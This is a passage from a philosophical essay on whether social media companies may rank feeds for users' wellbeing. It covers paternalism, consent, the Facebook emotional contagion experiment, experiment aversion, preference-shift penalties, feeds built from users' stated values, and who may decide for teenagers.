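Friendship is a harder case because the company would be judging particular people. Suppose a man's oldest friend is bitter and argumentative, and a model predicts that he will feel better if he sees less of her. Demoting her posts might well improve his mood. But he should decide whether to put up with her, just as Donohue's son should choose between the coats.

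So Donohue's own test counts against some wellbeing targets. Companies may treat users' wellbeing as a reason to act, but if they pick a contested target for adults without asking them, they are making a decision that belongs mainly to those adults.

### Four cases

The table applies the three definitions to changes an adult user might encounter. In these examples, the company introduces the hidden weight and the time cap solely for users' good, and users can't switch off the cap.

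| Change | Dworkin | Rubel, Castro and Pham | Shiffrin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wellbeing weight that users don't know about | Probably paternalistic, if users have a right to know about it | Paternalistic, if the company would use it whatever users wanted | Paternalistic, if the company thinks it knows better than users how they should feel |
| A daily time cap | Paternalistic, because it limits users without their consent | Paternalistic, if the company would impose it whatever users wanted | Paternalistic, if the company thinks it knows better than users how to spend their time |
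| A goal the user chose, such as "less news after 9pm" | Not paternalistic, because the user consented | Not paternalistic, if the company would drop it on request | Not paternalistic, if the company follows the user's own understanding of the goal |
| Demotion of posts that harm third parties, such as calls to harass someone | Not paternalistic, because it is for someone else's good | Not paternalistic, for the same reason | Usually not, but it could be if the company acts because it doesn't trust readers' judgement |

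These answers depend on the company's motives. If the company also expects the hidden weight to keep people on the app, it is not acting *only* for their good, so the weight is not paternalistic under Dworkin's definition or that of Rubel and his co-authors. The same is true of the time cap if the company hopes it will please regulators. Shiffrin's definition does not require the company to act only for users' good. Companies nearly always have commercial motives too, so under the other two definitions most of them would not count as paternalistic, for a reason that ought to make users more suspicious.

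The time cap restricts people more than the hidden weight does, but they know about the cap and can complain or leave. The weight takes away no options, but people don't know about it and so have no occasion to object, which is a good reason to worry about it more than its small effect on any one evening would suggest.

Ranking for a goal the user chose can become paternalistic if she later wants something else. Suppose she asks for less news after nine, then wants to follow an election one night and finds that she can't. Some people would want the feed to hold them to their choice. Dworkin describes a similar argument that we might agree to seat-belt laws in advance because we know we give too little weight to the future. Whether a user's earlier choice should bind her depends on what she agreed to.

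If a company demotes fitness posts to protect readers, the people who wrote those posts lose part of their audience. Dworkin calls restricting one group to protect another "impure" paternalism, and gives the example of banning the manufacture of cigarettes to protect smokers.

### Hidden influence

In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for a nudge that software tailors to each person and keeps adjusting as new data comes in. An ordinary nudge, such as the placement of food in a cafeteria, stays the same and is visible to everyone. A feed can learn that one user lingers over photos of old friends on Sunday evenings, show those photos first, and try something else once they stop working. Yeung argues that this constant tailoring makes hypernudges unusually powerful and hard to notice. A feed that responded to people's moods would be a clear example of a hypernudge.

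This may not count as manipulation, because most accounts of manipulation require an intention to manipulate. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, points out that such an intention is hard to find when an algorithm has learned from data what works. In Graff's example, Alice sees photos of her friends at parties and becomes dissatisfied with her evenings at home. Her feed then shows her an advertisement, and she buys tickets to see a band she only vaguely likes. The algorithm had learned that people like Alice click on such advertisements after seeing such photos, though perhaps nobody at the company intended this.

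Graff argues that the company is still in the wrong if it predictably puts users' autonomy at risk and could avoid doing so. A housing company is similarly at fault if it neglects a building that then collapses on its tenants, whatever its intentions. To be autonomous, Alice must be able to act for good reasons, and her choices must fit reasonably well with her wider plans. If she had decided to spend her free evenings learning French, a feed that kept tempting her out to concerts would make her less autonomous, even if she enjoyed each one.

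The strongest reply is that engagement ranking already steers users. Alice's feed influenced her even though it had no wellbeing term. Brown argues that ranking by behaviour frustrates second-order desires, which are desires about what to want, such as wanting to prefer studying to scrolling. A wellbeing term that reflected Alice's own plans could therefore make her more autonomous.

This reply refutes the assumption that a feed without a wellbeing target leaves people alone, but it doesn't justify secrecy, because a company can steer people towards wellbeing and tell them so. Telling them may not make the steering much less effective. Dworkin cites a study of end-of-life care in which default options worked just as well when people knew that someone had chosen the default for its effect. Brown wants recommenders that users can control and that explain their recommendations, which would also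 let Alice correct a feed that had misunderstood her.

Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, claims that recommenders deprive people of liberty by exerting a controlling influence on them. That seems too strong, at least for a feed that people can ignore or close. But Varshney also suggests measuring the problem with the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a psychological questionnaire that covers how far people act in line with their values, how much interest they take in their own experience, and how easily others control them. A company could compare average scores with and without the wellbeing term. Lower scores with the term would be a warning, but unchanged scores would be less informative because people can't report an influence they haven't noticed.

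### The company's own interests

A dating app that finds someone the perfect partner may lose them as a customer. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, use this example to show that the best recommendation for a user can be a bad one for the platform. A company that sets its own wellbeing target has a similar conflict. It can define healthy friendship as frequent messaging, which keeps people on the app, even though many of them would be better off meeting for dinner.

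Good intentions don't remove the conflict, though Fox (2019) argues that care and concern make a paternalist less blameworthy. This is a better excuse for Rob, who is worried about a friend, than for a company that sells advertising.

But people with a financial interest can still give good advice. Dentists earn money from fillings, and most of us trust them anyway, partly because they have to follow professional rules and we can get a second opinion. The interests of a company and its users also partly overlap. For example, YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos did not reduce its watch time in the end. And giving up on wellbeing wouldn't remove the conflict, because the company would go back to ranking for engagement, with even less to restrain its commercial interests.

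The conflict is therefore a strong argument against letting a company define wellbeing on its own, but a weak one against letting it aim at wellbeing. Milano and colleagues favour designs that explicitly represent the interests of users, providers, the platform and society. If the ranking formula had one term for the user's benefit and another for the company's revenue, an auditor could see how much of one the company was giving up for the other.

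### What a company doesn't know about its users

Mill thought that ordinary people know far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can. A platform may record that a widow spent forty seconds on a post about grief without knowing that her husband has died, or whether the post helped. Even if it asked her, it couldn't observe how she would have felt without seeing the post. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* describes this as a fundamental challenge for anyone testing a recommender that aims at welfare.

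Companies can also fail to predict even whether a simple measure will make people use an app more or less. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a "sleep reminder" campaign on a major short-video platform, meant to reduce late-night use. Instead, both late-night and overall use rose, and the increase lasted. The researchers' explanation is that the campaign changed what people saw, and the recommender used the new information from their responses to match videos to them more closely afterwards. The study measured engagement, so it doesn't show whether users were worse off.

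The best reply is that users are often ignorant too. Participants in the workshops described earlier often couldn't tell how their feeds affected them. A company that compares feeds across thousands of users could discover, for instance, that people sleep badly after watching long videos late at night. One person would struggle to work that out from experience.

This gives the company an advantage in knowing what works, but not in knowing what a particular user wants from life. The natural solution is for the user to choose the goal and the company to use its data to find posts that serve it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose something similar for chatbots. Users could opt in to a mode that aims at their long-term wellbeing, and choose whether the chatbot should carry out their requests, think problems through with them or challenge them. The chatbot would have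 to give reasons when it disagreed, and users could overrule it.

If the company knows too little about the widow, it would do better to ask her than to leave the wellbeing term out of her ranking. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* offers two formal criteria for when a recommender should abstain from recommending, and tests them on simulated travellers. But a feed has to show something, and without the wellbeing term her feed would return to engagement order, which takes even less account of what she wants.

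## What it would take for a user to consent to a target

A company that asks the widow what she wants from her feed could treat her answer as permission to pursue that goal. Consent is permission that a competent person gives voluntarily, understands, and can normally withdraw. These conditions come mainly from medicine and research, where people usually agree to one operation or one trial. Someone who sees 300 posts a day receives the results of about 110,000 ranking decisions a year, and nobody could approve them one by one.

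A user can therefore consent only to an aim and to some limits on how the company pursues it. An investor who hires a fund manager consents in a similar way. She doesn't approve each trade, but she agrees to an aim such as steady income, rules out some investments, gets regular reports and can take her money out.

### What each condition demands

If a platform offered a 40-year-old a feed meant to make her less anxious, she would need to know which proxy the company uses, over what period, and what she might lose before she could give informed consent. Telling her the target is "less anxiety" isn't enough, because in the earlier example the same three posts ranked in opposite orders depending on whether the platform measured calm after a session or support-seeking over three months. She probably doesn't need to know the value of λ. It would be more useful to tell her that she will see fewer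 posts about illness, including fewer from friends.

A user could read an accurate notice and still not understand how the target affects her feed. The company could check by showing her two versions of yesterday's feed and asking which one it had ranked for calm.

Whether a user's agreement is voluntary depends on what happens if she refuses. If the only alternative is to leave the app where all her friends are, her agreement is little evidence of what she thinks of the target. She needs the option to use the same app, with the same friends, without the benefit term.

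Most laws presume that adults are competent to make such decisions. An anxiety disorder doesn't by itself make someone incompetent, though a panic attack would be a bad time to ask for consent. For a minor, a parent's permission and the minor's assent also matter.

A user should be able to withdraw consent as easily as she gave it. Withdrawing stops the ranking, but it can't restore a friendship that faded over six months because the feed demoted the friend's posts. The company should tell her about risks like that before she agrees.

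### Data, experiments and targets

A user might agree to any of three things without agreeing to the others. She might let a platform use her viewing history to choose posts. She might let researchers assign her at random to one of two rankings for a month. Or she might want the platform to try to make her calmer.

Terms of service deal mainly with data, though they may also cover experiments if they mention research or testing. According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, social media platforms don't ask users to consent to A/B tests, which compare two versions of something on different groups, and users are rarely aware of them. A general clause about improving the service doesn't specify a state that the company will try to bring about in the user, so accepting it can't amount to consent to a wellbeing target.

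### The emotional contagion experiment

In January 2012 Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people for a week to test whether emotions spread between friends online (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*). Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list, and a post could be both. It classed 46.8% of posts as positive and 22.4% as negative.

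One group saw fewer positive posts from friends. Each time a user loaded the feed, every positive post had a fixed chance of being left out, between 10% and 90% depending on the user. A second group saw fewer negative posts in the same way. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of all posts at random. For example, removing 10% of positive posts removed 4.68% of all posts, so the matching control lost 4.68% of its posts at random. The missing posts were still on the friends' own pages, and private messages were unaffected.

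The researchers then counted emotional words in the users' own status updates:

| Change to the feed | Positive words written | Negative words written |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts | −0.10 percentage points | +0.04 |
| Fewer negative posts | +0.06 | −0.07 |

The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations and the smallest was 0.001. Participants each wrote roughly 200 words that week, so the largest effect was about one fewer positive word for every five people. The researchers argued that even the smallest effect would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook.

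However, the Facebook experiment measured the words people posted, which may not reflect their moods. Someone who sees a gloomy feed might keep good news to themselves without feeling any worse. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that Facebook made anyone sad, but it shows how easily a company can experiment on people's emotions without telling them.

The researchers argued briefly that users had consented. Software counted the words, so no researcher saw any of the text, and they wrote that this made the study consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy. Every user accepts that policy before opening an account, which they said constituted informed consent. But protecting users' privacy doesn't show that they agreed to an experiment. A user could be happy for software to count her words and still object to Facebook hiding her friends' good news.

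Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* identifies two main complaints in the outcry over Facebook's experiment: users had given no consent beyond accepting the standard terms, and no third party had meaningfully reviewed its ethics. Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University at the time, but its review board decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. Live Science's *Journal Addresses Uproar Over Facebook Emotion Study* reports that critics also said the researchers had not adequately allowed users to opt out.

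The journal responded within weeks. Verma, its editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the Common Rule, the American government's policy on research with human subjects, treats informed consent and a chance to opt out as best practice in most cases. The journal expects researchers to follow the rule, but Facebook, as a private company, did not have to. Verma stood by the decision to publish but was concerned that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

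The experiment clearly failed the information condition and gave users no practical way to withdraw. It may also have failed the competence condition. The only requirement the paper mentions for taking part was using Facebook in English, so some participants may have been minors.

### Objections to tests of acceptable policies

Facebook would probably have attracted less criticism if it had reduced negative posts for everyone and never studied the effects. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, think this inconsistency is common. In their 16 studies, 5,873 people read about a decision and rated how appropriate it was.

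In one study, participants read about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some read that the director would print it on doctors' badges, some that the director would put it on posters, and the rest that the director would randomly assign patients to one or the other to see which worked better. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the badges 3.93 on average and the posters 4.35, but the test only 2.74. In the four experiments where the researchers analysed comments, 18% of people judging a test complained about a lack of consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those judging a policy. The researchers never told participants whether anyone would ask for consent.

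Objecting to tests on people who don't know about them can leave users worse off. Pearson, an education company, was criticized for testing encouraging messages in its software without telling students. Students who saw no messages attempted more problems. If Pearson had relied on intuition instead of a test, it might have given everyone the worse version.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offer the simpler explanation that people object to an experiment if they object to either of the policies it compares. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dessert with one of these ingredients is bad for 30%, but 60% would object to an experiment that assigns people to one dessert or the other, even if nobody dislikes experiments. In seven of the nine scenarios, the researchers estimated how each person would have rated the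 policy they liked less. Those ratings averaged 3.44, and the experiments scored 3.48, so the aversion disappeared. The researchers think the other two scenarios, including the hospital one, had design problems.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, answered with five studies in which the same people rated both the policies and the experiment comparing them. They still found people who approved of both policies but objected to the experiment. Another team later concluded that the effect is neither general nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) dispute that conclusion in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, because the team's own direct replication reproduced the effect. The inconsistency therefore seems real in some cases, but it is unclear how common it is. None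 of the scenarios in the original studies involved a social media feed.

People may have objected to what Facebook did to their feeds rather than to being part of an experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that the well-known controversial experiments included policies people would have disliked even outside an experiment, and few people would approve of a company hiding their friends' good news.

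People who insist on consent for tests but not for policies could become consistent either by accepting tests without consent or by asking for consent to policies too. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that it is often reasonable to insist on consent before someone imposes an untested policy. The case for consent is strong for a wellbeing target, which is aimed at an adult's mood, may last for years and is hard to notice. But if companies needed consent only for tests, they would have a reason to launch their rankings untested. It would be better to ask users to consent to the target and to say in the same request that the company will test whether the ranking works.

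### When the feed shapes the answer

A company might change the feed without asking for consent, then ask users a year later whether they are glad of the change. But the feed may have influenced their answers. Suppose a feed designed for calm shows a user very little politics. She gradually loses interest in politics, and then says she likes a feed without it. The ranking may have caused her approval, so her approval is weak evidence that the ranking was good for her. The same is true of people who say they are happy with a feed designed for engagement.

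Later approval still has some value. Someone who takes a course on opera and comes to love it is glad she went partly because the course changed her taste, and we don't usually dismiss her opinion for that reason. But she chose the course, knew what it was for and could have dropped out, none of which is true of someone whose feed has a hidden wellbeing target.

One response is to predict these changes before launching a feed. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), by Carroll and colleagues, notes that recommenders trained for long-term results have an incentive to make users easier to satisfy. Preventing a system from planning ahead doesn't solve this, because short-sighted systems can change people's preferences too. Carroll and colleagues train a model on records of past behaviour to predict how an untried ranking policy would change users' preferences.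 They then define a "trust region" of policies believed to be safe and train the recommender to stay inside it. In their tests, these recommenders avoided manipulative behaviour, such as changing people's tastes to make them more predictable, while still generating engagement.

A simple version of the idea gives each policy a score:

policy score = predicted engagement − k × (predicted shift beyond the permitted limit)

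Here k sets how heavily to penalise a shift. Suppose politics makes up 30% of a user's interests. The model predicts that after a year this share would be 25% with a chronological feed and 5% with the calm feed. If the limit is 10 percentage points either side of the chronological result, anything from 15% to 35% is allowed. The calm feed's result is 10 points below this range, so its score falls by 10 × k.

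Deciding who sets the limit is difficult. Carroll and colleagues leave it to the system's designers to judge which shifts are undesirable. In the example, the designers chose the chronological feed as the reference, but chronological feeds affect people's interests too. If they had used the user's present preferences, they would have preserved any effects the old engagement feed had already had on them, and penalised changes she might welcome, such as losing interest in celebrity gossip that she wishes she didn't read.

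The user is the best person to say which changes she wants, and she should do so before the new ranking begins, so that the feed she is judging has not shaped the standard she judges it by. Earlier feeds will still have influenced her. The designers would also have to translate her answer into numbers, and their predictions could be wrong.

### Feeds built from users' stated aims

Researchers have tested feeds that start by asking users what they want. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, rank posts on X by 19 basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified, such as caring, achievement and tradition. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system multiplies each rating by its weight and adds the results. If a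 user sets caring to 1, achievement to −0.5 and the other values to 0, a post rated 6 for caring and 3 for achievement scores 6 − 1.5 = 4.5.

The researchers tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by particular values. In the first study, 141 American adults completed a questionnaire about their values, then compared two unlabelled versions of their own feed, one ranked by a value they held strongly and the other by X's algorithm. Asked which version contained more of that value, they chose correctly in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the second study, 250 adults used sliders to set how much weight each value received. Those who changed one slider later identified the feed ranked with their settings 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed more than one.

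These numbers bear on whether users understand what they have agreed to. If people either recognised the feed or guessed at random, 61.5% correct means they recognised it in only about 23% of trials, compared with about 45% with one slider. A wellbeing feed that combined several aims might be just as hard to recognise, so a long menu of settings could give users more nominal control while making it harder for them to understand what they had chosen.

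Among the 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders, the settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with their questionnaire answers, so the sliders did reflect something about the users. The new order of posts had almost nothing in common with X's order. But users were rearranging posts that X's algorithm had already selected, so someone could consent to the new order and still have no say over which posts were available to rank.

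Bonsai lets users describe what they want in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and instructions, which the user can edit, then scores posts against them. In *BONSAI*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026) tested it with 15 adult users of the social network Bluesky, all but one of them academics, for a median of 11 days. Participants built 36 feeds. In 15 of these they asked to filter something out, often because it was irrelevant or upsetting. Some felt freer because they could like a post without worrying about getting more of the same.

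Participants sometimes found it hard to put a wish into words. One wanted to see less of a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through the conflict. Annotators judged 70% of a sample of posts relevant to what users had asked for, and said 7% should have been excluded. Participants could usually connect a post to one of their instructions but struggled to tell how it had got into the feed.

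An interview can help people who don't know what to write. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 Americans to describe a feed they would like. Half then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities they wanted in posts. The other half wrote a second description with written guidance on what to consider. Each person then compared the feeds that their first and second descriptions produced from a fixed set of Bluesky posts.

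| Second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| After written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview clearly helped, but more than a quarter of people still preferred the feed from their first attempt. Some found the interview feed repetitive because they had specified so much that the feed had little variety.

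People who had been interviewed also gave lower ratings to posts from their *first* feed than people in the other group did. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the questions made them think harder about what they wanted. If so, the interview may have uncovered preferences they already had or helped to create new ones, and we can't tell which from the ratings. A company seeking approval for its own target could also choose questions that led people towards it. Users should therefore be able to see and correct the summary of their answers, as they could in this study.

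These studies measured whether adults could recognise, use or prefer a feed, not whether it made them less anxious or improved their friendships. They make it more plausible that users can choose a target, but a company would still need trials to find out whether its ranking achieves that target.

### Most people leave the settings alone

Participants in such studies are usually paid, curious or both, whereas few people on real platforms ever adjust a control. By the platform staff's earlier estimate, a company with 100 million users would be choosing for at least 98 million of them. Even among Bonsai's 15 volunteers, only four put sustained effort into their feeds. Five made minimal changes and were satisfied, and six found their first feed fell short, then gave up on it or built another. El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which companies point to controls that few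 people use while continuing to rank for engagement.

Leaving a setting alone is sometimes weak evidence that a user doesn't mind it. Most Instagram users brought back the hidden like counts, so those who left them hidden may well have been content. But a user who does nothing about a change in ranking may not know about it. A company shouldn't claim that such users consented to a wellbeing default, though it might be able to justify the default in some other way.

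Asking everyone once, when they open an account, would take the least effort and reach far more people than a settings page does. But people's aims change. The widow may want other people's stories of grief in the first few months and be tired of them a year later. A single agreement would also let a company get permission for a modest target and later replace it with a more ambitious one.

If the company asks too often, though, people will click through without reading, as many do with cookie notices. A reasonable compromise is to ask again whenever the target or its proxy changes or the company greatly increases the weight on it, and otherwise perhaps once a year. The company wouldn't need to ask about small adjustments with the same aim, just as a fund manager doesn't call the client about every trade.

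Users should also be able to withdraw at any time, from within the feed. Several Bonsai participants wanted to make changes while they were reading, when they could see what was wrong. Some people may prefer a delay, such as a rule that switching off a late-night limit takes effect only the next morning. That is compatible with consent if the delay is short and the user chose it. Withdrawal should also cover what the company has learned about users' moods, so they need to know in advance whether the company will delete their survey answers or keep using them.

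The company could also use renewal to reduce the circularity problem. Before asking a user whether she wants to continue, it could offer her two weeks without the benefit term for comparison. Two weeks wouldn't undo a year's change in her interests. Someone who is sleeping well for the first time in months may also not want to risk a break, so she should be free to renew without one.

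## Who may decide for a teenager

Most people would accept that a 40-year-old may switch off a wellbeing feed she dislikes, but far fewer would leave that choice entirely to a 13-year-old. Hardly anyone thinks that a person's judgement changes overnight at 18, so a 17-year-old's claim to choose must be stronger than a 13-year-old's and weaker than an adult's. How strong it is depends on why adults have authority over children.

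### Reasons for treating children differently

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to other people, never just for the adult's own good. He excluded anyone under the legal age of adulthood from this rule, because he thought people who still need others to take care of them also need protection from their own actions.

Mill's reason for the exclusion doesn't quite fit an age limit. He wrote that liberty applies once people can improve through free and equal discussion. A 15-year-old who gives up dieting videos because a friend explained what they were doing to her has shown that ability, at least on this subject. Mill's rule still allows adults to steer her feed until she comes of age, but given his reason for it, they should probably try talking to her first. Mill also applied the exclusion to whole societies he considered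 "backward", which he thought a despot could rightly govern for their own improvement. That should make us wary of anyone who claims authority over people who supposedly aren't ready to run their own lives.

In *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), Schapiro argues that adults may decide for children because children can't yet make choices that are fully their own. Bad choices don't explain it, she thinks, because adults make them too and we usually don't interfere. A blind adult may turn down a guide dog, for example. She compares a child to a friend who, during a severe depression, wants to quit a job she normally enjoys. We might say that the friend is no longer herself, while a child is "not yet herself" because she is still working out which of her impulses to act on and which to resist. Adults should therefore treat what she says as a serious proposal, but they have the final say.

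Engagement ranking looks bad on this view because it learns from impulses that a child hasn't yet learned to question, then gives her more of whatever triggered them. But Schapiro doesn't think adult control is automatically better than impulse. Adults have to earn their authority by protecting children's interests and helping them learn to govern themselves. As far as possible, they should also act on principles that the child could one day adopt. A father who bans videos after ten because his daughter needs sleep gives her a principle she can accept or dispute, which a hidden wellbeing weight doesn't do, however well it works.

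Schapiro's theory fits toddlers better than teenagers. Franklin-Hall (2013), in *On Becoming an Adult*, points out that people between about 14 and 18 have all the major cognitive faculties of adults, while plenty of adults act on passion or are still searching for themselves. Schapiro answers that adolescents are trying out identities in an earnest kind of play. If so, a feed should be slow to treat a phase as a settled taste. A 14-year-old who spends two weeks watching goth make-up videos may be tired of them by the holidays, unless the feed keeps the interest going. Rapoza (2026), in *Your teenager is still figuring out who they are*, argues that an algorithm optimised for engagement shouldn't shape the possibilities at that age. The same objection applies to an algorithm optimised for calm, because it would shape them too.

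Franklin-Hall defends a different reason for treating teenagers paternalistically. He argues that even if a 16-year-old and a 40-year-old had the same abilities, it could be right to interfere more with the 16-year-old, because interference early in life intrudes less on that life as a whole. On this view, a company or parent could set a protective default for 16-year-olds without claiming that they are incompetent. But his main concern is education, which gives people more to choose from later, so the argument is weaker for a feed that only makes a teenager's evening calmer.

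### The right to an open future

In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that children have a "right to an open future". Only adults can exercise some rights, such as choosing a religion or a career. Feinberg thought adults must hold these rights in trust for a child, because someone can violate them before the child is old enough to exercise them. In his example, cutting off a baby's legs violates its future right to walk down the street. The trustee protects the child's rights partly against the child and partly against the parents, according to *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001). That makes the idea attractive to anyone, including a company, who wants a say in a family's affairs.

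How much this right demands is disputed. In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, Millum distinguishes three readings:

- On the strong reading, a child should reach adulthood with as many options as possible.
- On the moderate reading, a child should have a reasonable range of skills and options.
- On the weak reading, adults must only protect a child's developing capacities, such as the ability to reason.

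A feed couldn't satisfy the strong reading of the right to an open future. If it divided 300 posts a day equally among 100 interests, each would get three posts, and a teenager would learn very little about any of them. The moderate reading is more plausible, but it requires someone to decide which options matter, and Millum argues that Feinberg provides no method for doing so. He also rejects the argument that our duty to respect the future adult's choices requires us to protect those choices now. Respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what they decide at the time. If you ask to borrow my pen today and I say yes, it doesn't matter that I would refuse tomorrow. In *No right to an open future*, Millum concludes that the justified claims people make in the name of this right rest on children's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights.

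Feinberg's example is also unlike anything a feed normally does. If a feed stops showing a teenager chess videos, she can still play chess or join a club, but she is less likely to think of it. This narrowing is real, but a company can address it without deciding what sort of adult she should become. It can check whether its ranking is removing interests from her feed, tell her when it is, and make it easy to bring them back.

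### Best interests and evolving capacities

International law protects children and gives them a growing right to be heard. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified the 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child, which in most cases defines a child as anyone under 18. Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in decisions about children, which gives them great weight, although other considerations can sometimes prevail. Under article 5, parents should guide children in a way that fits the child's evolving capacities, so children should have more say as they understand more. Under article 12, adults should also give a child's views due weight according to age and maturity.

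The Committee on the Rights of the Child, the group of experts that monitors the Convention, applied these principles to digital services in *General comment No. 25* (2021). Such comments aren't legally binding, but governments and courts often rely on them. The Committee says that a child's best interests depend on context. Whoever assesses them should consider all of the child's rights, including the rights to find information, to have a say and to be protected from harm, and should be open about the criteria. A company that claimed to act in teenagers' best interests but wouldn't reveal its proxy for them would fail this last requirement.

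In discussing children's evolving capacities, the Committee notes that competence develops unevenly across areas of life. A 13-year-old may know how to avoid a scam but not know how a month of diet videos is affecting her. So changing all the controls at a single age would be easy to enforce but would fit many children badly. The Committee also wants governments to make parents aware that they should respect a child's growing autonomy and privacy. When a filter restricts what children can see or say, someone should explain why in language they understand.

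The Committee wants governments to ensure that nobody uses automated systems or information filtering "to affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions". This is awkward for any wellbeing target because, read literally, it rules out a feed designed to make children less anxious. The same reading rules out engagement ranking, which is meant to influence what children watch, and perhaps even a bedtime reminder.

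The Committee is probably concerned here with manipulation rather than every kind of influence. The passage appears under freedom of thought, just after a call to prohibit manipulative practices. Elsewhere the Committee asks governments to protect children from content that encourages suicide, and a recommender that hides such content is meant to affect what children do. But the Committee's example of manipulation is "emotional analytics or inference", which counts heavily against a company that infers a 13-year-old's mood from her scrolling and adjusts her feed without telling her.

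### The Gillick test and assent

We can't tell from either principle when a particular teenager is ready to make a particular choice. English medical law has a test for this. In 1980 the British health department advised doctors that, in exceptional cases, they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under 16, asked the courts to declare this advice unlawful. She won in the Court of Appeal but lost three to two in the House of Lords (*Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another*, 1985).

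Lord Fraser, one of the judges in the majority, held that a girl under 16 can consent to advice and treatment if she has "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to know what they involve. He thought it verged on the absurd to suggest that a 15-year-old couldn't agree to have a broken arm set. He said parents have rights over children for the children's benefit, and he endorsed an earlier judge's description of parental authority as a "dwindling right" that "starts with a right of control and ends with little more than advice".

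Understanding was necessary but not sufficient. Lord Fraser allowed a doctor to go ahead without the parents' knowledge only if satisfied that:

1. the girl will understand the advice;
2. the doctor can't persuade her to tell her parents, or to let the doctor tell them;
3. she is very likely to have sex with or without contraception;
4. her physical or mental health is likely to suffer without the advice or treatment;
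5. her best interests require the doctor to act without her parents' consent.

The government told the UK Parliament (2002) that it saw the ruling as a general principle that also covered consent to other kinds of treatment. However, English courts have held that a judge, and in some cases a parent, can authorise treatment that a competent minor refuses. A teenager who switches off a wellbeing feed is refusing something, so even the law most generous to competent minors doesn't clearly support a right to opt out.

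Researchers who study children face a similar problem, and usually ask for two agreements. Under American federal rules, parents give permission and the child gives assent, which means actively agreeing to take part rather than just staying silent. An ethics board decides which children are capable of assent, considering their age, maturity and psychological state. It can let a study go ahead without assent if it offers a direct benefit that is important to the child's health or wellbeing and unavailable elsewhere.

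Assent is a good model for younger teenagers because it gives weight to their agreement without leaving the decision to them alone. A company could tell a 13-year-old in a few sentences what it wants the feed to do for her, then ask whether she agrees. If only her parent has ticked a box, the company has permission but not assent. It would struggle to justify going without her assent under the exception for important benefits, since there is no direct evidence yet that ranking minors' feeds for wellbeing helps them.

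### Where the medical comparison fails

A doctor can talk to a girl, notice that she is confused, and urge her to tell her mother. Lord Fraser was willing to trust doctors with this discretion partly because their professional body could discipline any who ignored parents for convenience. The engineers who rank a feed never meet its users, answer to no comparable body, and work for a company that makes money from the time users spend on the app.

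The girl in Lord Fraser's test has also sought help for a specific problem, whereas most teenagers who open Instagram aren't ill and haven't asked anyone to improve their mood. A company can try to identify the ones who need help, but even with a proper anxiety questionnaire, most of the people flagged don't have the disorder, and guesses based on scrolling may well be less accurate.

Unlike medical treatment, a feed doesn't present a teenager with a single decision that she can weigh up with a doctor's help. A 15-year-old's judgement may be fine on Saturday afternoon and much worse at one in the morning after a break-up. If she agrees to a wellbeing target in September, we still know little about whether she will understand or want it in March.

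Some of the differences between recommender settings and medical treatment favour less adult control. One badly chosen video usually does far less damage than the wrong treatment, and a teenager can often undo a bad setting the next day. For most settings, then, she should probably need less competence than she would to consent to surgery. People also learn to make better choices by being allowed to make minor mistakes.

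*Gillick*'s practice of judging whether someone understands the choice in front of them, rather than whether they are mature in general, does carry over. The side-by-side comparison of feeds suggested for adults could show whether a 15-year-old understands a limit on fitness videos. It would work better for teaching her about the setting than for deciding whether she can use it, because teenagers would quickly share the answers online. Legal scholars also disagree about how closely rights should track such abilities. Buss, in *What the Law Should (and Should Not) Learn from Child Development Research*, questions the conventional view that the law should assign rights according to the capacities that researchers measure.

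### Four claimants to authority

The teenager, the parent, the company and the state can each claim some authority over the feed. The table compares what they know, what they want and whom they answer to.

| Claimant | Knowledge | Motive | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager | Knows her own aims, friends and moods, but may not foresee effects years ahead | Has the most at stake, but may put tonight before next year | Lives with the results |
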